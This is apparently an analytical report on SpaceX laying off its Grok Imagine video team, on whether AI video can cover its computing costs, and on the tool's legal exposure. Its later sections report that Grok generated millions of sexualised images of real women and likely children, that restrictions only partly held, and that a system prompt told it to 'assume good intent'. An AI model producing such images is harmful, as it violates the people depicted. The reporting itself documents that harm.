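The strongest evidence against the robotics argument is a Fortune article published the same day as the news of the layoffs, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). Shao reported that OpenAI started the year expecting models like Sora to be the best route to useful robots, then found it could apply its general models directly. Guanya Shi, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI now seems to treat robotics as one more use of general intelligence, like coding and legal work.

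Nvidia's researchers published a test of this idea on 14 October. They used RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated object-handling tasks for robots, and gave GPT-6 Astra no additional training on robots. Song reports that the model succeeded 74.8% of the time when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which let it keep track of what it had already done. It succeeded 66.3% of the time when it produced actions without Codex. The best specialised robot policy on the same leaderboard succeeded 51% of the time.

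If a model trained mainly for language, code and images can beat specialised policies, SpaceX could reasonably expect a better Grok to do the same, without a video generator. But the test doesn't settle the matter, because it compared Astra only with the policies on one leaderboard, didn't measure what a world model could add to Astra or those policies, and used simulated tasks. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, points out that good results in simulation often aren't repeated in real use, and that a factory robot can't wait for a distant data centre to answer or stop working when the connection fails. He also cites Russ Tedrake of MIT, who says general datasets can't replace the data that robotics companies collect on factory floors.

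Delay is also a problem for video models. Even the faster versions of Wan need 5 to 14 GPU-seconds for each second of 720p video, so a robot with one GPU would have to pause for longer than the movement takes. Lower resolution would shorten the delay. Video models are more promising for testing and training robots beforehand, when the delay doesn't matter, and Astra's score in a simulator doesn't remove the need for that work.

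Other companies are still paying for specialised robot models. Song reports that Figure, which makes humanoid robots, plans to use up to 100,000 GPUs to train such models, more than twice as many as Grok Imagine seems to have needed in total. People in the industry also told Song that general models are helpful but still far from replacing specialised ones. They work on the specialised models, so they would probably say this whether or not it were true. OpenAI also has a reason to describe the change as progress, because it is under pressure to cut its losses before a possible share sale.

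### Attracting users to Grok and X

The commercial argument is that Grok Imagine doesn't have to earn a profit by itself if it leads people to subscribe to Grok or spend more time on X. SpaceX made a version of this argument when hiring. In March, SpaceXAI advertised for engineers on the Imagine product in *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), promising work on features "reaching hundreds of millions of users". This is a recruiter's description of the possible audience, not a count of the people who make videos.

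The company acted as if Grok Imagine attracted subscribers, since it put the tool behind a paywall in March and then added a cheaper plan.

The strength of this argument depends on how many subscribers SpaceX would lose if Grok Imagine fell behind its competitors. At $10 a month each, about 500,000 subscribers would cover the pay of 60 people who cost $1 million a year each. It would take another 4.9 million to match the rent that the team's roughly 13,000 training GPUs could earn. Those are large numbers for a single feature, and SpaceX hasn't published anything that shows whether Grok Imagine brings in that many subscribers.

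The loss would also come slowly. Most subscribers have no immediate reason to leave, because the tool still works and the combined subscription has also included Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium since October. If competitors release much better video models in 2027, cancellations will show SpaceX how many people were paying mainly for Imagine.

### The job advertisement

QbitAI reported that SpaceX was hiring a "Model Engineer, Multimodal Understanding" at about the same time it laid off the video team. The job covered both understanding and generation and paid $160,000 to $250,000. The company's own job listings point to a more ordinary explanation for the opening than the start of a new and perhaps cheaper team.

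SpaceX had been advertising nearly the same job for months. SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) listing for multimodal understanding first appeared on 17 April, almost seven months before the layoffs, with pay of $180,000 to $440,000. The company later changed the title but kept the job number. The retitled listing, SpaceX's *Sr. Model Engineer, Multimodal Understanding*, offers $220,000 to $357,000 for the same duties, which include generating images, video and audio, modelling the world and building agents. SpaceX seems to have replaced xAI's single job title with a series of grades. QbitAI probably saw the next grade down, which would explain the lower pay.

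One change in the job requirements counts slightly against a revival of video. In April, applicants needed hands-on experience training multimodal models. In the later version, they need only write good code and have trained a large model of any kind. SpaceX may have used standard requirements for all its model engineers, but a company trying to replace 60 video specialists would more likely ask for video experience.

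QbitAI reported that SpaceX cut all its multimodal staff, but the advertisement is for jobs on "the multimodal team", so that team may have survived the layoffs separately from the Imagine group. However, job advertisements can stay up after a team is gone. Song found that OpenAI was still advertising robotics jobs after it broke up its robotics team. An investor's website shows SpaceX's latest description of itself above the old advertisement for the Imagine Model team. The site marks that advertisement as more than six months old, so a current company name on a listing doesn't prove that anyone is hiring.

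### The Supercharger team and Dojo

Rehiring people it had laid off would be a clearer sign that SpaceX was rebuilding, and Musk has done this before at Tesla. At the end of April 2024 he dismissed the roughly 500 people who built and ran Tesla's Supercharger network of fast-charging stations. Within two weeks, Bloomberg reported that Tesla was rehiring some of them, including Max de Zegher, who had run charging in North America. The network kept growing, from fewer than 60,000 charging points that spring to more than 70,000 by mid-2025.

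Tesla needed those people immediately because it had stations under construction and had promised other carmakers that their customers could use the network. Nobody outside SpaceX is waiting for the next version of Grok Imagine in the same way. Video engineers can also find work at other AI companies quickly, so SpaceX may have less time to reverse the layoffs.

Dojo was Tesla's project to build a supercomputer with chips of its own design. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Musk had shut it down. About 20 of its staff had already left to start a company, and Tesla moved the others to different computing projects. Musk called the second version of Dojo an "evolutionary dead end". In January 2026, he said Tesla would restart work on the third version because the design of another chip, AI5, was going well.

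Tesla could restart Dojo because it had never stopped designing chips. Most of SpaceX's video specialists have left, so SpaceX would have to recruit before it could resume video work. The two cases show that Musk is willing to reverse himself, but they are well known because he did, and counting only the projects that came back would make any closure look temporary.

### Licensing a model or returning later

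SpaceX can get many of the benefits of video research from other companies. It already plans to have Grok Bot use Midjourney for images. Runway's *Video Model Licensing* offers the company's world model as a base for robot software, and customers can train the model further on their own data and run it on their own computers. Runway has also released Praxis-1, a robot model developed from its video work, which anyone may download, adapt and use commercially without a licence fee. SpaceX has plenty of GPUs to run such models, and it could keep a small group working on image and video understanding for Grok.

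Depending on a supplier has drawbacks. The robot maker Figure began working with OpenAI in 2024 but ended the partnership a year later to develop its own model. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that robot AI has to develop together with the hardware. A company that owns its model can use each day's failures in the next round of training, while a customer has to persuade its supplier to do so. This is a serious objection to relying on a supplier for robots, but a much weaker one for an app that makes short clips.

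Waiting could also make it cheaper to return to video. Open video models are improving, and distillation has greatly reduced the cost of running them, so a new team in 2028 could start from a much better public model than xAI had. OpenAI closed its first robotics team in 2020 and built another from 2024. The first team had relied mainly on simulation, but methods had since changed, and the new team collected movement data from remotely controlled robots. Little of the first team's experience would have been directly useful.

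SpaceX keeps the Grok Imagine model, the code and the training data. It loses the engineers' unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments failed, which parts of the data caused strange faces, and which test scores to ignore. New staff would have to repeat some of those mistakes, using expensive GPU time. They might also struggle to judge whether a licensed model was any good, or to adapt it. This knowledge will matter less as video methods change, so the layoffs would hurt SpaceX most if it decided to return to video within the next year or so.

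## Whether AI video can pay for its computing power

SpaceX has little financial reason to return to video unless a video service can earn as much as the same chips would elsewhere. Sales to developers, who pay for each second of video, may already earn nearly that much. But most people who make AI videos pay far less or nothing, and OpenAI closed its video service, Sora, in 2026 after it lost a lot of money. In China, Kuaishou and ByteDance have found paying customers, although Kuaishou's AI video business still loses money and ByteDance doesn't publish results for its own.

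### The price that matches the rent

To earn as much as renting out the same chips would, a video service has to take in at least:

price per second of video = rent per GPU-hour × GPU-seconds per second of video ÷ 3,600

SpaceX's contracts imply rents of between $5.27 and $11.46 per GPU-hour. An unoptimised open model needs 340 GPU-seconds for each second of 720p video, so at $10 an hour the video would have to earn about $0.94 a second, or $4.72 for a five-second clip, to cover the rent. With distillation, the same model might need only 14 GPU-seconds, which would lower those figures to about $0.04 a second, or 19 cents a clip. The model's efficiency therefore matters much more than the rent, which varies only by a factor of about two.

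The GPU-seconds in this example are for an H100, but some of the GPUs that SpaceX rents out are newer and faster. A chip that made video twice as fast would need seven GPU-seconds instead of 14, and the break-even price at $10 an hour would fall to 2 cents. Using H100 speeds with the rent for newer chips probably makes video look more expensive than it is.

The formula counts only the time chips spend making videos. If training takes one GPU-hour for every two spent on serving, as Coignion and colleagues estimate, the 14 GPU-seconds become 21. If the serving and training chips are busy 80% of the time, the total rises to about 26 GPU-seconds, and the price at $10 per GPU-hour rises to 7.3 cents per second of video. That price excludes salaries and other costs.

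### What developers pay

xAI charged developers $4.20 per minute of video in February, or 7 cents a second. Hu gives a similar price, about RMB0.5 a second, for Seedance 2.0 Mini, a cheap version of ByteDance's video model. The Chinese company MiniMax charges RMB0.8 a second for its H3 model at 2K resolution, according to Wang Huiying (2026), in *三条路线、一个赛点*. Wang writes that this is less than a third of the usual price in the industry, which would put the usual price above RMB2.4.

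The table converts these prices at RMB6.82 to the dollar and shows how many GPU-seconds each would buy at the lowest and highest rents in SpaceX's contracts.

| Model | Price per second of video | GPU-seconds covered at $5.27 an hour | GPU-seconds covered at $11.46 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 (February) | $0.07 | 48 | 22 |
| Seedance 2.0 Mini | $0.07 | 50 | 23 |
| MiniMax H3, 2K | $0.12 | 80 | 37 |
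| Usual price, based on Wang | More than $0.35 | More than 240 | More than 110 |

Coignion and colleagues' energy estimate for the average AI video works out to 16 to 25 GPU-seconds per second of video. If Grok Imagine was about average, its sales to developers covered the rent that Anthropic paid in June, and possibly the higher rent that Google pays. Even at 33 GPU-seconds, which is the higher estimate for the faster variant of Video 1.5, a price of 7 cents per second of video would match a rent of $7.64 per GPU-hour.

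MiniMax's price is harder to explain, because a 1080p clip takes about four times as much computing as a 720p one, and 2K is at least as sharp as 1080p. Even a distilled model might need around 60 GPU-seconds at that resolution, more than the price covers at Google's rent. MiniMax may have cheaper chips, generate smaller videos and enlarge them, or accept a low margin to attract developers. Wang notes that nobody knows yet whether H3's pricing can be profitable.

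MiniMax has also released H3 for other companies to run on their own hardware. That limits what other suppliers can charge, since large customers can rent GPUs and run H3 themselves if that is cheaper. As video models become more efficient, competition may force suppliers to pass much of the saving on to customers.

### Free users and subscribers

Developers pay for every second of video they generate, but in consumer apps a few paying users often have to cover everyone else's costs. If a service needs to bring in 7.3 cents for each second it generates and users pay for only one second in ten, each paid second has to bring in 73 cents. At that price, the service would have trouble competing with a company that sells only to businesses.

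Whether a subscription covers the cost of making video depends on how much each person uses the tool. SuperGrok Lite costs $10 a month, which covers about 50 five-second clips at 4 cents a second. Someone trying out versions of one scene could use that up in an evening, while a subscriber who makes three clips a month leaves a large surplus. But the subscription also includes the chatbot, so only part of the $10 is available for video.

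xAI said users made 1.245 billion videos in 30 days during Grok Imagine's most heavily advertised month. If the videos averaged six seconds and each second took 14 GPU-seconds to generate, they would have kept about 40,000 H100s running continuously. Renting those GPUs for the month would cost around $153 million at Anthropic's June price, about as much as 15 million SuperGrok Lite subscribers pay in a month. X subscribers paid nothing extra for the tool at the time, so cost is a likely reason xAI restricted access in March.

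Other companies also earn very little per user. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts the revenue of Kling, Kuaishou's video generator, at roughly $4 a year per registered creator, and concludes that a small group of paying customers supports many free users. Wang reports that PixVerse, a Chinese video start-up, had 16 million monthly users in October 2025 and just over $40 million a year in subscription revenue. That is about $2.50 a year per monthly user, enough for roughly a minute of video at 4 cents a second.

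### Sora from launch to closure

OpenAI gave a limited group access to Sora in early 2024 and opened it to the public later that year. It released an iPhone app in September 2025 and an Android version soon afterwards. The app topped Apple's US App Store and passed one million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to iDrop News' *Sora-ry, Not Sorry* (2026). Its main attraction was letting users put real people into lifelike short videos.

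Sora's daily users peaked at around one million shortly after the launch and soon fell by more than half, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a DeepLearning.AI article. OpenAI still couldn't easily meet demand. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* reports that Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, wrote "Our GPUs are melting", and that the company limited free users to six videos a day at the end of 2025.

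On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to focus its staff and computing power more narrowly, and that it would shut down the app, website and developer API. The day before, OpenAI had published advice on using Sora safely and promised to keep improving its protections, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*. Either the decision came very late, or the people who wrote the advice didn't know about it.

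Journalists and researchers have given additional reasons. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI had already moved Sora's chips to a new model, code-named Spud, that powers coding and business products. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, industry sources told The Verge that Sora was behind competing models. Fudan University's *After the Wave* (2026) attributes OpenAI's exit to running costs, competition and changed priorities. These explanations are compatible, because a company that needs chips has an obvious reason to take them from a service that is expensive to run and behind its competitors.

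### What Sora cost

OpenAI hasn't published Sora's costs, and estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. DeepLearning.AI's article puts the loss at roughly $1 million a day. *Why Sora failed*, an automatically generated summary and therefore a weak source, gives $15 million a day for serving alone. Hu cites estimates of around $10 million a day, but also writes that computing cost more than $10 million a month. The daily figure would come to around $300 million a month.

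The break-even formula can test these numbers. If a million people each made six 15-second videos a day, they would generate 90 million seconds of video. At 14 GPU-seconds per second of video and $10 per GPU-hour, that would cost $3.5 million a day. To reach $15 million, Sora would have needed about 60 GPU-seconds for each second of video. That is possible for a new model, especially at the peak, before OpenAI introduced the six-video limit. But with half as many users, it would have needed 120, even if all of them made six videos a day. The $15 million figure may describe the busiest weeks, while a loss of around $1 million a day seems more plausible for the months before the closure.

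*Why Sora failed* also gives lifetime revenue of $2.1 million. That probably counts only in-app purchases, since people could also get Sora through ChatGPT subscriptions at $20 or $200 a month. Just 10,500 subscribers paying $200 for one month would bring in the same amount. But many of these people would have subscribed to ChatGPT anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of their money should be attributed to Sora.

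### The app, the developer service and the research

The app is the easiest part of the closure to explain because it had many free users and demand was falling. No Film School's *OpenAI to Say Goodbye to Sora* argues that AI video in general isn't very popular. Sales of Kling and Seedance suggest that this is too broad, but AI video may be unpopular with people making clips for fun.

Developers were a better source of income because they paid for what they used. Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?* points out that closing the API also removed Sora 2 from other companies' products, including Adobe's. OpenAI could have kept the API open and raised its price, but developers can quickly switch to a better model, so the service would soon have needed a successor to Sora 2. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the Sora team proposed training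 a new model, which would have made videos inside ChatGPT. OpenAI decided against it because of the training cost and gave up video generation.

OpenAI closed its video product but kept its research on simulating the physical world. SpaceX did nearly the opposite by cutting the developers and keeping the product open. In the short run, that preserves the subscription income, but also the kind of serving costs that OpenAI wanted to escape.

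### The plan to revive Sora

Sora may return under another owner. On 13 October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was in talks with a start-up that makes AI video for film-makers. The start-up was founded by Peebles, the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox. Zhidongxi (智东西) gives the fullest retelling in *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). The start-up would adapt Sora and sell it as software or a service, and OpenAI would receive shares in the start-up. The two sides hadn't settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which it would need to change Sora extensively. Neither had commented publicly.

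*Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo* (Alcolea, 2026) describes the result as a tool for Hollywood. A month earlier, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that the founders wanted to train their own video models. Starting with Sora would save them part of that work.

The talks suggest that people who know Sora well think professionals would pay for a better version. They don't show that OpenAI has changed its mind about the economics, because OpenAI would receive shares without finding the GPUs, hiring a new team or selling to studios, and would lose little if the start-up failed. Hu adds that the old Sora often gave random results that users couldn't reproduce, and the new company would have to fix this before many professionals would buy.

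### Kling's financing and losses

Kuaishou runs one of China's largest short-video apps, with 417 million daily users. It released Kling, its AI video generator, in June 2024 and sells it through subscriptions, credits and an API. In July 2026 it raised outside money for Kling. TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI raises nearly $3 billion in funding* (2026) and many others treated the deal as a success for AI video.

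*Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the investors included technology companies, state funds and entertainment firms. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all took part. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reported that the investors agreed on 2 July to put in about $2.8 billion, and that China's national AI fund and another investor later agreed to add RMB1.4 billion.

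Under the terms in Kuaishou's stock exchange filing, *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026), investors could buy up to 16.67% of Kling for $3 billion, which implies a value of $18 billion for the whole company. The price reflects their hope that the business will grow. It doesn't show that Kling has earned anything like that amount or that it makes a profit.

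Kling's investors can also ask for their money back, with 8% simple interest a year, if the company hasn't gone public by 30 October 2031. RMB100 invested for five years would return RMB140. Kling might not have the cash to pay everyone, but this right still makes their investment less risky than ordinary shares, so they may have accepted a higher valuation than they otherwise would have.

Kling's revenue grew very quickly. In *Kling AI Annualized Revenue Run Rate Hits USD240 Million in December 2025* (2026), Kuaishou reported that Kling's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) had risen from $100 million in March 2025 to $240 million in December. By March 2026 it had reached about $500 million, so the investors valued Kling at 36 times its annualised revenue. SpaceX paid about 13 times annualised revenue for Cursor.

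Kling took in about RMB1.1 billion in 2025 and lost RMB1.9 billion, according to the July filing, so it spent around RMB2.70 for every RMB1 it earned. The figures are unaudited, and the filing gives no gross margin, so the loss could come mainly from serving videos, training new models or paying staff. Staff must account for a significant part of it, because Kling's development team has more than a thousand people, according to Jiemian's *估值180亿美元！快手可灵AI融资30亿美元，腾讯阿里等加持* (2026). SpaceX laid off about 60 people from a team that had built a comparable product.

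Hu, citing the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, reports that Kling isn't expected to break even in any quarter until the end of 2028. The forecast is very uncertain because chips and models will have changed a great deal by then, but it shows that even optimistic investors have agreed to wait.

### Slower growth at Kling

Kling's growth seems to have stalled after March. South China Morning Post's *Kuaishou beats estimates* reported that its revenue was about RMB650 million in the first quarter, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Revenue was just over RMB850 million in the second quarter, and stockbrokers expected about the same for the third, according to DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*. Kling's annualised revenue of $500 million in March is equal to about RMB852 million a quarter. So it had already reached its second-quarter level in March, and if the brokers were right,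 it stayed there until September.

A new version of Kling may have helped since then. Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, told investors on 19 November that Kling's billings had risen after Kling 4.0 became fully available on 15 October (Luo [罗茂林], 2026, *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升*). He attributed growth to businesses using the API and to professional subscribers. Billings can include subscriptions paid for in advance, so they can rise before revenue does.

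Kuaishou planned to invest about RMB26 billion in 2026, up from about RMB15 billion, mainly in computing power for Kling and its other large models, according to Dolphin Research's *Kuaishou (Trans)* (2026). The 2026 figure is more than seven times Kling's annualised revenue, although the hardware will last several years and other products use it too. Kuaishou reported a third-quarter loss of RMB960 million and its shares fell 11.3% the next day, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026). The company's advertising and live-streaming revenue also fell, so Kling was only part of the cause.

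Kuaishou plans to rent more of Kling's computing power instead of buying it, according to *快手三季报B面* (National Business Daily (每经网), 2026), so the break-even formula will be a fair description of its costs. At Anthropic's June price, $500 million a year would rent about 10,800 GPUs, and Kling would have to do all its training and serving with fewer than that to make a profit. Chinese rents may be quite different because US export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

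### ByteDance's Seedance

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese version Douyin, released Seedance 2.5 in July. The model can generate 30 seconds of continuous video, use up to 50 pictures, clips or sounds as references, and change a selected moment without remaking the whole clip. These features matter most to makers of advertisements and short dramas, who need the same characters to appear in many scenes. DoNews reports that nearly 95% of the short-drama industry uses Seedance.

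ByteDance's AI video business may be much larger than Kling's. Wang cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that Seedance and related products bring in about $2 billion a year, roughly enough to pay for the computing power of Doubao, the company's chatbot. But that comparison leaves out the cost of making the videos. If Seedance used $1.5 billion worth of computing to earn $2 billion, only $500 million would be left for Doubao. Wang also writes that the large Chinese companies still tend to spend more on AI video than they earn from it.

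ByteDance's pricing is more direct evidence of the difference between consumers and businesses. The day after OpenAI announced Sora's closure, ByteDance's consumer app, Jimeng, ended a large discount for its top subscribers. Hu reports that the credits needed for a 15-second video rose from 45 to 120. In April, Jimeng added a faster queue at 210 credits. ByteDance later offered developers the cheap Mini model. Hu argues that higher consumer prices drive away people who won't pay and save GPUs for those who will, while low developer prices bring in large orders.

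This suggests that the old consumer prices weren't covering their costs, at least while chips were scarce. ByteDance could also raise prices more easily once a well-known competitor had announced its exit.

### Why Grok Imagine's position was weaker

Kling and Seedance have more professional customers than Sora did. BriefGlance's *Kuaishou's AI Bet* attributes 60% of Kling's revenue to professional uses, though it doesn't make clear how Kuaishou defines them. On the November earnings call, Cheng described work with film festivals, studios and a 4K animated feature, according to ITBear's *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026). Grok Imagine's market was closer to Sora's. It had an API from January, but xAI aimed the tool mostly at people using X and Grok, and didn't offer developers 1080p until August.

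The Chinese companies can also earn money from AI videos after customers have made them. Short dramas keep people watching, and their producers buy advertising to promote them. National Business Daily reports that the number of short dramas active on Kuaishou each day has more than quadrupled since January, and that advertising spending by this kind of business more than doubled in a year. SpaceX could in principle do the same with X, but X earned only $538 million from advertising in the third quarter, about a fifth of Kuaishou's total. Owning a video platform also doesn't guarantee growth in advertising, since Kuaishou's own advertising revenue fell by 11% despite the increase in short dramas.

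Copyright affects which customers will pay, since an advertiser can't safely use a clip that copies someone else's character. *Why Sora failed* mentions lawsuits over Sora and a planned $1 billion partnership with Disney. The partnership would have supplied licensed characters, but it ended without any money being paid. These problems may have made Sora less attractive to keep, though OpenAI's stated reasons for dropping it were focus and resources.

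Quality doesn't explain very well why some AI video products succeeded and others failed. Sora was reportedly behind its rivals, but Grok Imagine led Artificial Analysis' blind comparisons in February and ranked first there for animating still pictures in June, five months before SpaceX cut the team. The June ranking came before Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0, so it is poor evidence of how good Grok Imagine was by November.

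The biggest difference may be what else each company could do with its GPUs. Kuaishou has no customer like Anthropic to rent them, and ByteDance uses Seedance to bring business to its cloud service. OpenAI needed its chips for coding and business products. SpaceX did too, and it also had competitors willing to pay billions of dollars a month to rent them. A video business worth keeping at Kuaishou could therefore be a poor use of chips at SpaceX, even with the same costs and customers.

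If Grok Imagine needed about 38,500 H100s, renting them at Anthropic's June price would cost about $1.8 billion a year, or about $440 million a quarter. The annual figure is more than three times Kling's annualised revenue and nearly as much as LatePost reported for Seedance. In the third quarter, SpaceX's solutions and infrastructure business earned roughly $1.4 billion from everything except its largest customer and Cursor. Grok Imagine would have had to supply almost a third of that to cover the rent, which seems unlikely for one feature of a subscription.

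A more efficient model could have changed the result. Serving would account for about two-thirds of the $1.8 billion. If the team had cut the computing needed from the industry average to 5 GPU-seconds per second of video, serving would have cost between $240 million and $380 million a year in lost rent, less than Kling takes in. Training would have added to that cost, and SpaceX may already have made some of these savings.

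## Safety and legal duties after the cuts

SpaceX kept Grok Imagine open in November with only a few people to run it. That is riskier for this tool than for most software, because it can alter photographs of real people. In the winter of 2025–26, X users got Grok to make so many sexual images of women and children that several governments opened investigations. Three US states have sued over such images since the layoffs. SpaceX has the same legal duties as before the cuts, and it isn't known who now works on the tool's safety.

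### How many images Grok made

In December 2025 xAI let all users make and edit pictures with Grok, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). A user could reply to someone else's photo on X and ask Grok to show the person in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the altered picture publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

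To find out how many were sexual, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to classify whether the picture was sexual. After a manual check of a selection, they cautiously estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. Its AI-assisted analysis found 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok made about 4.6 million images in that period, so the sample implies about 3 million sexualised images in all. The estimate for children is:

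101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

The Times figure is the safer one for women. The Center's estimate of 23,000 for children is better known but rough, because the sample had only 101 cases and chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. A bigger problem is that the Center counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so some of the 23,000 may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of that material, which treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image meets the legal definition.

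In January, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero," according to The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) (the state suing is New Mexico, despite the headline). His denial covers only naked images, so it doesn't directly contradict the Center's count. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and a court dismissed the case.

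### How well the restrictions worked

On 8 January X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

These measures worked in part. Conger and colleagues found about a week later that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could keep making sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reported that the app still undressed real people in images. Removal was also slow. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the Center's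 sample were still public on X.

All of these checks date from January and are poor evidence of how the tool behaves now, because xAI released new video and image models between June and August. Outsiders also can't repeat the January counts for the app. Journalists could count the pictures on X because Grok's account posted them publicly, but only SpaceX can see most of what people make in private.

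### The lawsuits in the United States

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed the newest case on 1 December in a state court in Santa Fe. Faisal's *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (2026) lists the defendants as Musk, xAI, X, X Payments, SpaceX and SpaceX Super Intelligence. The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexual images of New Mexicans without their consent, including some of real children. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) quotes the state's claim that Grok would alter a photo "no matter how young that individual is".

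The state also alleges that employees, testers and users warned the company, and that its managers ignored the warnings. This could become the most important part of the case, because the state is asking for $5,000 for each wilful violation of its Unfair Practices Act. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that Torrez's press release doesn't give dates for the warnings. A warning from before December 2025 would be far more damaging than one that came after the pictures had spread widely on X.

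New Mexico makes six claims, some of which have little to do with pictures, such as misuse of children's data and unauthorised practice of law and medicine. It wants a jury trial, the company's profits from the alleged conduct, and an order to end what it calls a public nuisance. No court has tested the allegations. But the state recently won a case against Meta under the same consumer law, so SpaceX has reason to take this one seriously.

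Virginia and Oregon had sued on 23 November, also under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, that they misled the public about the January restrictions, and that limiting the tool to paying users "simply made that generation profitable". It wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that such images are "abhorrent", that it tightened its protections promptly when people misused the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) adds that the company has brought at least three federal lawsuits against users. Maruf's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* reports that the company filed one of these in July against a man it accuses of turning ordinary photographs into child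 sexual abuse material.

The company had faced legal action for most of the year. In January, California sent xAI a cease and desist letter, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, and 35 attorneys general from other states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to it jointly. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued that month over sexual images of herself, some based on childhood photos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Baltimore sued in March (Insurance Journal, 2026), and the law firm Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026) describes a class action on behalf of children.

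One ruling has gone in the company's favour. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. xAI sued to block it in July, arguing that it was too broad and violated free speech (Griffith, 2026, *Elon Musk’s AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban*). A federal appeals court then put the law on hold (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*). The hold doesn't settle whether the law is valid, and it doesn't protect SpaceX from the consumer protection suits.

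### Europe and Britain

The European Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok at the end of January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission said X had added Grok without assessing the risks, according to heise online's *xAI*. Vergnolle, who is studying the case, wrote on 3 December as if the investigation were still open. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

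In July the Commission approved X's plan to comply with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The plan probably concerns an earlier case, since the Grok investigation continued after the approval.

At the start of December, a second European law banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general tool like Grok Imagine can break this rule even if its maker never intended such use. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban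 on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper enforcement system.

Britain also began an investigation in January, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called the use of Grok for such images "disgusting". The articles from that month don't show where the British investigation stands now.

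### The work of keeping an image tool safe

Suppose a teenager uploads a classmate's photo and asks an image tool to undress her. Software can check the words and the photo before the model runs, and refuse if the request is sexual and the photo shows a real person. If the request gets through, another program can check the finished picture, or selected frames from a video, before the user sees it. Developers can also train the model to refuse and give it standing instructions, known as a system prompt. Virginia alleges that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words like "teenage" didn't necessarily mean someone was underage.

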